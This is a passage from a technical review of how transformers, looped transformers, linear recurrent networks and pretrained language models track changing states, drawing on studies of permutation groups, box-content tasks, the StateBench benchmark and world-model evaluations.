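*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* had already improved accuracy by combining written states with a bias in attention toward recent tokens. The bias suits the task because the latest state is always close by. For sparse parity, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that, within a certain polynomial number of steps, no method using approximate gradients of the final error can find the random set of positions that determines the answer. But a one-layer transformer that generates intermediate parities can learn the task in a logarithmic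 number of steps if it has extra data for checking them.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined how trained networks carry out a written step. They used the same three 60-element groups as Merrill and colleagues, including A_5. When they wrote out each state, GPT-2-style transformers learned sequences 100 times as long as their number of layers. The transformers also handled sequences combining kinds of group element that had never appeared together in training, so they had not simply memorized patterns in the input.

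Activation patching on A_5 pointed to the first MLP at the current update's position and to the late MLPs at the position of the last written state. Some attention heads carried the update from the first position to the second. Of the 3,600 possible pairs of update and state, exactly 60 lead to any given next state. Many neurons in the late MLPs responded to roughly one such set of 60 pairs and raised the score of the resulting state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state in this way, and 15.5% matched their set perfectly. Inputs activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and nearly separate sets otherwise. The network had therefore learned something close to the automaton's transition table, with each entry spread over several neurons.

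Such a table predicts how mistakes in the network's own text should affect its accuracy. Wrong states earlier in the chain had almost no effect. A wrong last state cut accuracy on the next state to 1.7%. This drop was expected, because applying the right permutation to a wrong state always gives another wrong state. After training on chains with such mistakes, accuracy rose to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network then recovers the right state from its hidden vectors at the previous step. Networks also adapted to training chains with some states left out. A probe could read the next state and the two after it from a single vector, and the more distant states appeared in later layers.

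### Fetching the right update

Despite this robustness, models that wrote out their steps did not generalize far beyond their training lengths. Zhang and colleagues trained networks without position encodings on sequences of up to 20 updates. The share of fully correct chains was 98.3% at length 21, 52.7% at 23, 8.8% at 25 and zero at 30, while an LSTM stayed at 100%. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. It was always right after 32 moves, its training limit, but only 35.6% of the time after 64 moves and 0.8% after 256, the same rate as guessing among the 120 arrangements.

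The transition table is the same at every length, so the model is more likely to fail at retrieving the update than at looking up the next state. In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval and lookup separately in a simplified one-block transformer. Its input lists L actions, then a starting state and the states that follow. As in Ebrahimi and colleagues' chain-of-thought task, attention has to learn to look back a fixed distance, here L tokens. A logic module has to learn a matrix for each action.

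Three quantities describe the training. A is the share of attention on the right action, which starts at 1/L. R measures how closely each learned matrix matches its own permutation, and S measures how closely it matches the permutations of the other actions. At first attention is spread almost evenly, so the module learns a blend of all the actions, and R and S both rise. Apart from factors they share, the equations are

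- growth of R − S ∝ A
- growth of A ∝ L · A(1 − A)(R − S).

Attention and the matrices thus improve each other. After a slow start, attention concentrates on the right action and the matrices quickly align with the correct ones. The equations closely matched simulations averaged over 100 sets of starting weights.

Accuracy on the final state rises much more suddenly than accuracy on a single step. If each step is right with probability ρ and there are N states, the final answer is right with a probability of about

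((N − 1)/N) · ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))^L + 1/N.

With five states and 100 steps, a ρ of 95% gives 20%, no better than chance. Raising ρ to 99% gives 43%, and 99.9% gives 91%.

Forner and colleagues' model illustrates the length problem, although they did not test it on other lengths. A network that has learned to look back 20 tokens will fetch the wrong action when the input contains 25. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* also links success on longer inputs to how reliably attention concentrates on the right item, which it shows depends on the task's algebraic structure. It proves that a transformer can gradually learn to handle longer inputs by training repeatedly on its own solutions.

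### How many steps a network must write

Every written state requires another pass through the network, so shorter chains would save computation. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer in which each head copies from a single position must write a number of steps proportional to N to compute the parity of N bits.

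Suppose the chain were much shorter than that. By an argument like Hahn's for hard attention, we can fix a small fraction of the bits so that each vector computed from the input depends on at most a constant number of the free bits. Each written token can then make the chain depend on only a limited number of additional free bits. Fixing those bits too determines every written token and therefore the answer. Most of the input is still free, but changing it no longer changes the answer, which is impossible for parity.

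The argument implies that these transformers need no written steps to recognize a regular language if fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, with any number of inputs per gate, can recognize it. For every other regular language, they need a number of steps proportional to N.

The proof does not extend to soft attention, since four soft-attention layers can compute parity with no written steps. But Amiri and colleagues' experiments on strings of up to 500 bits suggest that trained networks need long chains too. Writing only every second or third running parity still worked, but larger gaps generally did not. Replacing the parities with rows of dots helped much less, even when the rows were much longer than the input.

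### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers many times, so it can take more steps without writing anything. If E stands for the embedded input and H_k for the hidden vectors after loop k, a common form is

H_k = F(H_{k−1} + E).

A looped transformer can learn the sequential algorithm, which ordinary transformers are too shallow to run on long inputs. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers an automaton's transition table followed by up to 32 input symbols, and ran one loop per symbol. The state at position k became readable at loop k. They then copied the hidden vector at position 8 after loop 8 from one run into another. Every later state and output followed the first run's continuation in all 237 pairs where the two continuations differed, and in each of ten networks.

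More loops can also undo a correct answer. On the same inputs, networks trained on only the last position's answer were 100% accurate at loop 32, 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64. When each training example had a label at one randomly chosen position, accuracy was still 99.8% at loop 64. This training rewards keeping an early position's answer until the loops end. Even so, freezing each position's vector as soon as its answer became readable cut accuracy from 100% to 4.1%, while freezing it four loops later did not reduce accuracy.

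Looping alone extends the range only modestly. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, a wider block with four layers raised accuracy to 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40, but every network was near chance on 40 to 80. For one network, accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps rose from 20.0% with one loop per swap to 29.4% with 1.25, but was only 24.4% with three. No number of extra loops brought accuracy on the longest sequences well above chance. These networks were trained only on final arrangements, which don't specify how much work each loop should do.

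Wang and colleagues' method, Progress-Aligned Recurrence (PAR), turns the middle eight layers of a 24-layer pretrained model into a repeated block and trains loop k to predict the state after k moves. After each loop, it also rescales every hidden vector to the size it had after the first loop, so that the vectors don't grow or shrink over hundreds of loops. The table gives the percentage of fully correct arrangements of five objects. RLT is another looped design.

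| Trained on up to 32 moves | 256 moves | 512 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Written steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RLT | 97.3 | 55.7 |
| PAR | 99.5 | 95.5 |

Both parts of the method matter. In a simpler version of the task, networks without rescaling failed before inputs reached twice the training length. Most networks trained only on final answers failed by about four times that length, though one lasted to eight times. With both parts, all three runs were still nearly perfect at 16 times the training length.

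A shortcut that a network has already learned can also hinder PAR. When Wang and colleagues started PAR on A_5 from a network that already solved 16 moves in a single pass, it reached only about 1.4 times the training length, compared with 16 times when they started from the original pretrained model. PAR was also less reliable in larger models. With seven billion parameters, accuracy at 16 times the training length averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 33 points over three runs.

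*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that looping in depth can't support indefinite state tracking, because each update still moves the state to a later stage of the computation. PAR avoids this limit by adding a loop for every move, but a network with a fixed number of loops eventually has none left for further moves. Recirculation instead sends later representations back to earlier layers. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, add a similar recurrence over time through the middle layers, so that intermediate results don't have to pass through written tokens. These recurrent connections make each token depend on later-layer results from earlier tokens, which hinders the parallel training that ordinary transformers allow.

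### Letting a recurrent state change sign

Linear recurrent layers carry a state from token to token but keep much of that parallelism. Their update has the form

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t,

where the current token determines A_t and b_t. Because linear updates compose associatively, a scan can compute them in parallel.

Many of these layers can't track parity because they restrict the eigenvalues of A_t, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, to between 0 and 1. A toggle must send the vector h_even to h_odd and h_odd to h_even. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b_t and gives

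A(h_even − h_odd) = −(h_even − h_odd),

so A needs an eigenvalue of −1. DeltaNet, a widely used linear design, multiplies one direction of the state by 1 − β and leaves the others unchanged. Its original range for β is 0 to 1. Extending the range to 2 allows a factor of −1. If β is 2 for every 1 in the input and 0 for every 0, the state along that direction is (−1)^k times its starting value after k 1s, and its sign gives the parity.

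The same operation can swap two objects. If the direction is (1, −1)/√2, a factor of −1 exchanges the first two entries of the state and leaves the rest alone. Rotating three objects takes two such flips in different directions. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gets the second flip by letting an existing gate in the layer take negative values. One such layer can represent S_3, S_4 and A_5, and runs at 96 to 97% of the original layer's speed. Three layers are enough for any finite group.

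Flips also help when the training data show the state only occasionally. In their earlier work on Python sessions, Siems and colleagues trained networks of 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands that encoded permutations from S_5, with print statements at most eight commands apart. DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task and stayed accurate on sessions of 128 commands with print statements 16 apart. A transformer and a DeltaNet with the original range did not learn to track the state. In the successful network, a single head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2. Scaling β down in that head sharply reduced accuracy, but scaling it down in any other head in the layer had no effect.

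Linear updates have more trouble when a program makes hidden random choices. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2 and then prints one of them, and the printed value shows that no swap occurred. The correct belief goes from certainty to an even split and back to certainty. A linear update can set the ruled-out half to zero, but it can't rescale what is left, because that requires dividing by the sum of the state's remaining entries. After 20 such rounds, the remaining entry is about a millionth of its original size.

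### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

Small errors are a problem even when every update is visible. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* considers sequences that return every state to itself, as two toggles do. Their combined effect on the hidden vector is Ah + b. If this leaves the vectors h_1 and h_2 of two states in place, then

A(h_1 − h_2) = h_1 − h_2.

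An error in that direction therefore doesn't shrink, and new errors add to it. Once the vectors for one state spread out by about half the distance between states, the network starts to confuse the states. A nonlinear update can pull a slightly wrong vector back toward the right one.

The recurrent networks in the study were trained on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest length at which the better of the one- and two-layer versions reached at least 90% accuracy, after a search over settings and random seeds.

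| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, linear | 60 | 60 | failed |
| Mamba with negative factors, linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet, linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, linear | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Recurrent network with input-controlled gates, linear | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network, nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

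The theorem doesn't set a length at which a linear network must fail, and one such network worked up to length 1,000 even on S_3. A network can track state over a long sequence without correcting its errors if they are small enough.

### What the extra range costs

The next table compares range and the computation required for T updates. "Range" is the longest length with at least 90% accuracy, divided by the longest training length. The tasks differ, so small differences in range mean little.

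| Remedy | Range | Work that must happen in sequence | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encodings, fixed depth (Jung and colleagues) | below 2 | one pass | final state |
| Written steps (Zhang and colleagues) | about 1 | one pass in training, T passes in use | every state |
| Looped block (Jung and colleagues) | about 2 | T loops | final state |
| Looped block with a target per loop (Wang and colleagues) | 16 | T loops | every state |
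| Linear recurrence on S_3 | 0 to 17 | parallel in training, T small updates in use | every state |
| Nonlinear recurrence on S_3 | at least 17 | T small updates | every state |

A loop takes much more computation than a recurrent update, because it processes the whole input again. Tracking 512 moves with PAR takes 512 loops over the full list of moves. One variant of PAR needs fewer labels, however. It uses the model's own answers for the first k moves as the target for loop k, so training needs only final answers. On the simpler task, this variant was 85% accurate at 16 times the training length.

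Written steps have the shortest range in the table, but they are the only remedy here that adds sequential computation without changing an ordinary transformer's architecture. The model can also be trained on them in parallel, since the training text already contains the correct states.

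## State tracking in pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned state tracking from examples of the task, whereas a pretrained language model learns to predict text. It might still answer questions about a changing state correctly, represent that state in its internal vectors, and compute it by a mechanism known from small trained networks. These are separate claims, because a model can answer correctly by finding the last sentence about an object, without keeping a running state, and a probe can decode a state that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

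### Boxes that gain and lose objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tests all three claims with a task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, lists up to 12 operations and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. Suppose the pen is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, and the cup and the key are in Box 2. The operations are "put the coin into Box 1", "remove the key from Box 2" and "move the pen in Box 0 to Box 1". The model should then complete "Box 1 contains the" with the lamp, the coin and the pen, in any order.

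One study tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without training them further. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the objects in the queried box. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91.3% of the time when one operation affected that box and 57.3% when seven did.

CodeLlama-13B, which they examined most closely, did much worse. For the internal analysis, they gave it plain text to complete, with no worked examples. In that set-up it never exceeded 28.5%, even when they left out empty boxes. In a simpler test with a single PUT operation, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its full answer was right only 19% of the time. Much of the internal analysis therefore explains how the model finds one correct object rather than all of them.

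### What the last token contains

For each of 100 possible objects, the researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the last token, "the". Global probes had to identify the box that held the object, or detect that no box did. Local probes only had to detect whether the object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama-13B's global probes stayed below 30% accuracy, while the local probes reached nearly 90%. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

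The gap between the global and local probes is smaller than it looks, because chance is about 12% for the global probes and 50% for the local ones, and most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box. If every box held one object, a local probe that always predicted "no" would be right 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative than accuracy. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there. The last token therefore contains information about the queried box, but the probes recover the box's contents only roughly.

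A model could instead update its record of the boxes' contents as it reads each operation. The researchers tested this by probing at the box number in each operation, where the model has already read the rest of the operation. Probes for that box's current contents had a recall of 29% and a precision of 13% in CodeLlama-13B, and 51% and 15% in Llama-3.1-70B. However, the probes used only the last layer, so they would miss a state that was readable in the middle layers but not in the last.

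The model might instead apply the operations one after another in successive layers at the last token. The earlier contents of the queried box should then become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. The researchers found no such order in either model. They conclude that the models gather the relevant information from the whole text in parallel, only after the query names a box.

### How objects enter and leave a box

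To find out how the models add objects, the researchers used path patching, which replaces the output of individual attention heads to see which later heads depend on them. In CodeLlama-13B they found a chain of four groups of heads:

- In early layers, heads at an earlier mention of the box number record where the object's name stands in the text.
- In middle layers, heads at the box number in the query fetch this position.
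- Other middle-layer heads pass the position on to the last token.
- In late layers, heads at the last token use the position to find the object's name and copy it.

The model uses much the same chain for objects in the opening description and objects added by a PUT operation. The two versions of the chain share many late heads but few early ones, although the early heads of one version can largely replace those of the other. The chain performs a lookup, which is much closer to the flip-flop's retrieval of a stored value than to composing permutations.

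Removal works differently. Adding "remove the key from Box 2" to a text raised the scores of most objects as possible next words, but raised the key's least, so the key fell in the ranking. The key also fell, though less, when the query was about a different box. Probes could read a "removed" tag both at the object's name and at the box number in the operation. Erasing this tag from the vectors, one layer at a time, made the model list the object again when done at the object's name in early layers, but had no effect on the removed object when done at the box number.

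The model's tag is therefore attached to the object, not to a particular object-box pair. This works in the original task because each object occurs only once, so removing it from every box gives the right answer. The researchers predicted three situations in which this method would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. A failure in the table means that the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Failures repaired, CodeLlama / Llama |
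|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The ring is in Box 3. Remove the ring from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | A ring is in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the ring from Box 0. Box 3 contains … | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Object put back | Remove the ring from Box 1. Put the ring in Box 0. Box 0 contains … | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

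The repair erased the tag at one layer, and the table gives the result for the best layer in each case. It fixed most failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. The second situation is the cleanest test, because a reader might think the instruction in the first was a mistake and meant Box 3. Putting an object back also requires the model to give the later operation priority, which erasing a tag can't achieve. The larger model almost always handled this case correctly, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few failures.

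Removals also lowered the rank of objects in unqueried boxes in most of the other models tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The effect appeared in some models with no code in their pretraining data, so training on code is probably not the cause. The researchers could not identify the full set of heads that carries out a removal.

### Why the models might not need a scan

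The box results look quite different from those of Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuned networks used a scan, combining updates over longer and longer stretches. The better evidence against a scan in the box results is that the probes found only weak traces of current contents at the operations, where a scan would leave running states. The probes for earlier contents do not distinguish the two methods. In a scan, the last position goes straight from products of recent updates to the final state, so probes of its earlier layers would also fail to find earlier contents.

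The researchers suspect that the models don't build up states because the operations name the objects. "Move the pen in Box 0 to Box 1" gives the pen's new location. The latest operation that mentions the pen always determines where it is, so each object behaves like a flip-flop and a model can find it without composing operations. "Swap the contents of Boxes 0 and 1", by contrast, moves the pen without mentioning it. To follow the pen through many such swaps, a model has to compose them.

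This explanation fits Li and colleagues' small test in English, which referred to positions ("swap positions 2 and 3") and found signs of an associative method. But their networks had also been trained on the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of naming objects from that of training. A fairer comparison would give one model the same sequence of changes twice, once with the new values named and once without.

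### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* makes this comparison for a model's answers with a benchmark called StateBench. Each problem starts as a program in the general tier, the hardest of the paper's four. The program swaps variables through a temporary one and sometimes assigns new constants. The researchers then rewrite the assignments that copy one variable to another to produce versions for the three easier tiers. The table shows one swap, starting from a = 8, c = 10 and t = 5, with arithmetic modulo 100.

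| Tier | Assignments | Final a, c, t |
|---|---|---|
| General | t ← a, a ← c, c ← t | 10, 8, 8 |
| Solvable | t ← t + 3, a ← a + 2, c ← c + 98 | 10, 8, 8 |
| Aperiodic | t ← 8, a ← 10, c ← 8 | 10, 8, 8 |
| r-trivial | t ← 5, a ← 8, c ← 10 | 8, 10, 5 |

All four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of assignments in the same places. In the r-trivial and aperiodic versions, no assignment depends on an earlier one. The problems have 2 to 16 variables, plus the temporary one, and 8 to 64,000 assignments. They come in six wordings, including code, spreadsheet cells, people moving between rooms, and facts scattered through unrelated text. Each problem comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so it can be used as a multiple-choice question.

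The researchers first trained networks with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. At the training lengths, transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers but not all of the general tier. Transformers without position encodings began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, stayed perfect on the three easier tiers at 250 times the training length. It also learned the general tier at the training lengths. On longer sequences in that tier, the version with negative eigenvalues, which let its state change sign, worked to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed soon after 256 assignments. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

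Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues solved the solvable tier, which is surprising because a linear update of this kind can't track parity in exact arithmetic. The paper shows that rounding can make this possible. In one example, the update multiplies a pair of numbers by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), rounding each product to two decimals before adding. This sends (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16) and back again, so the pair records whether the number of updates is odd or even. The paper does not show that the trained networks rely on such rounding.

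They also tested two pretrained seven-billion-parameter models: Olmo-3, a transformer, and Olmo-3-Hybrid, which adds recurrent layers whose state can change sign. Neither had been trained on StateBench. Both did well on the r-trivial tier and reached about 90% on the aperiodic tier, with accuracy falling on longer inputs. On the general tier, both were at chance at every length. The reported scores use whichever of the six wordings worked best for each model, so an unlucky choice of wording doesn't explain the failure. The hybrid's architecture doesn't explain its failure either, since small hybrids learned the general tier at the training lengths when trained on it directly. Ordinary pretraining apparently didn't teach the hybrid to use its recurrent layers this way.

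The Olmo models' results across tiers support the idea that naming values makes the task easier. The models did fairly well when an assignment named the new value and failed when it named only another variable, even though the two versions had the same length and layout. But StateBench measures only answers, so it doesn't show whether the models gather named values in parallel, or whether any pretrained model starts to use a scan when the values aren't named.

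### Frontier models on long inputs

The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from a list, so chance accuracy was close to zero. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers, but on the solvable and general tiers they fell to chance when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. At StateBench's typical 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, 10,000 tokens is roughly 400 to 700 assignments.

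The paper calls these systems reasoning models but does not report how much reasoning they could do or whether they could run code. Both matter because a model could solve a StateBench problem with a short program if it could run code, or write out every state if its reasoning budget were large enough. The results are therefore evidence that these models did not track state reliably over long sequences under the test conditions, but they do not show what the models could do with tools or a larger reasoning budget. Newer models may do better.

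It is also unclear how often ordinary programs require the harder tiers. The researchers examined short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the output. Nearly all steps qualified in many functions, but very few did in many others. The researchers interpret the high proportions as a sign that real code often needs the solvable or general tier. However, nearly every line of a short function can affect the output even if the function has no long chain of swaps or counts.

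### Programs that a model runs in its head

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested CWM (short for code world model), a language model trained on records of running Python programs. These records give the values of all the variables after each line of code, so the model writes out every state before it answers.

For long sequences, Rahmani used the permutation programs that Siems and colleagues introduced. Each program assigns whole numbers to five variables and then rearranges the values 8 to 128 times, and the model has to report the final values. The values can repeat, which makes the task somewhat easier than the full S_5 problem. In Rahmani's sample program, two variables start at 7 and two at 8, so only 30 arrangements are possible instead of 120.

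CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most of its errors began when it copied the wrong next command from the program, applied it, and continued from the wrong state. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, so that the model only had to track the state, accuracy was still 90% at 128 steps. CWM is therefore worse at retrieving the next command than at applying it, and retrieval probably also limited the small networks of Zhang and colleagues.

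GPT-5's accuracy also fell as the programs got longer. GPT-5 was told to give only the final values in its answer, although it may have reasoned before answering. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5 would do if it wrote out each state as CWM does.

On ordinary code, CWM's main problem was with text strings. It predicted the output of 85.0% of the CruxEval programs correctly, and 73% of its wrong answers involved strings, although only 46% of the outputs were strings. In a controlled test with ten examples of each type, it made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text values. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. Its average accuracy on individual string operations was 95.3%, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-step chains right. Rahmani attributes the extra errors to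 tokenization, since the same characters can become different tokens after each change. Poor results on code therefore don't always mean that a model failed to compose updates.

### Whether equivalent histories lead to the same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model tracks state by comparing the continuations it allows after different sequences. The test builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that any two distinct states of a minimal automaton differ in which continuations they allow. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

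Checking only whether a model's next step is valid can greatly overstate how well the model tracks state. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability doesn't track the board at all, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

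Three transformers learned from directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on a map with altered distances, and one on random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection readable by a probe | Same continuations after equivalent histories | Distinguishing continuations recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
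| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Even when a probe could read the location almost perfectly, the network often treated two routes to the same place differently. As a result, the network trained on shortest routes coped badly with detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, only 8% of its routes remained valid. In the same test, the network trained on random walks was right on all of its routes, despite scoring 50% for equivalent histories. That measure is strict and depends on a threshold, because a continuation counts as allowed only if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

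Besides the taxi networks, Vafa and colleagues tested eight general language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models read statements about where three people sit, and the state is the set of seating arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left one arrangement. But when two different sequences of statements left the same set of arrangements, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models reached 53%. Each statement can only rule out arrangements, so the set never returns to an earlier value and the task belongs to the r-trivial tier, the easiest kind of state tracking. Even here, correct final answers do not show that a model has a consistent internal state. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

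*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some networks instead track which next moves are legal. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned sequence models on small sets of examples whose labels depended only on the state, then checked whether the models gave the same label to new inputs with the same state. In the board game Othello and a task of moving along a lattice, the models tended to group inputs by their legal next moves. In a corridor where stepping into a wall is illegal, for example, this grouping would merge all the places between the walls, because they allow the same moves. Training a model to predict the next move directly rewards knowledge of the legal moves, but rewards finer knowledge of the state only indirectly.

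Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided the probability threshold by searching for illegal moves. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had an opponent choose legal moves that were likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, did so in 17% of games when the opponent played the legal moves the model ranked highest, 67% when the opponent played at random, and 97% when the opponent chose moves to provoke an error.

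Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to make a probe decode the board incorrectly. If the networks relied on the board state that the probe decodes, this attack should have been effective. In all 12 networks trained on random games, it caused fewer errors than random moves did. They conclude that the board states their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models' predictions. Other information about the board, which a linear probe on the last layer doesn't capture, might still affect the predictions.

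### Which mechanisms carry over

The links between small networks and language models vary in strength, and the evidence for each comes from particular models and tasks.

| Mechanism or pattern in small networks | Evidence from language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attention looks up a stored item | Patching of attention heads in the box task | shown for CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B |
| With written states, fetching the update is harder than applying it | CWM with correct commands supplied | shown for one model trained on program records |
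| Tasks that need only lookups are easier than those that need composition | StateBench scores | shown for answers, not for mechanisms |
| Networks learn a coarser version of the state | Grouping by legal moves in Othello and on a lattice | suggested by sequence models, not by general language models |
| Layers apply updates one at a time | No earlier contents in earlier layers in the box task | contradicted for that task |
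| Layers combine updates in a scan | Scan-like patterns after fine-tuning; only weak traces of running states in the box task | possible after training, unsupported without it |

The parity-associative algorithm has even less support, because the evidence for it comes only from networks trained on permutations. Prefix patching could test both associative algorithms in a language model without that training. The text would have to describe swaps without naming the objects, in sequences short enough for the model to answer correctly. On StateBench's general tier, the Olmo models failed even on the shortest sequences, so the test would need a more capable model whose internal vectors researchers can access.
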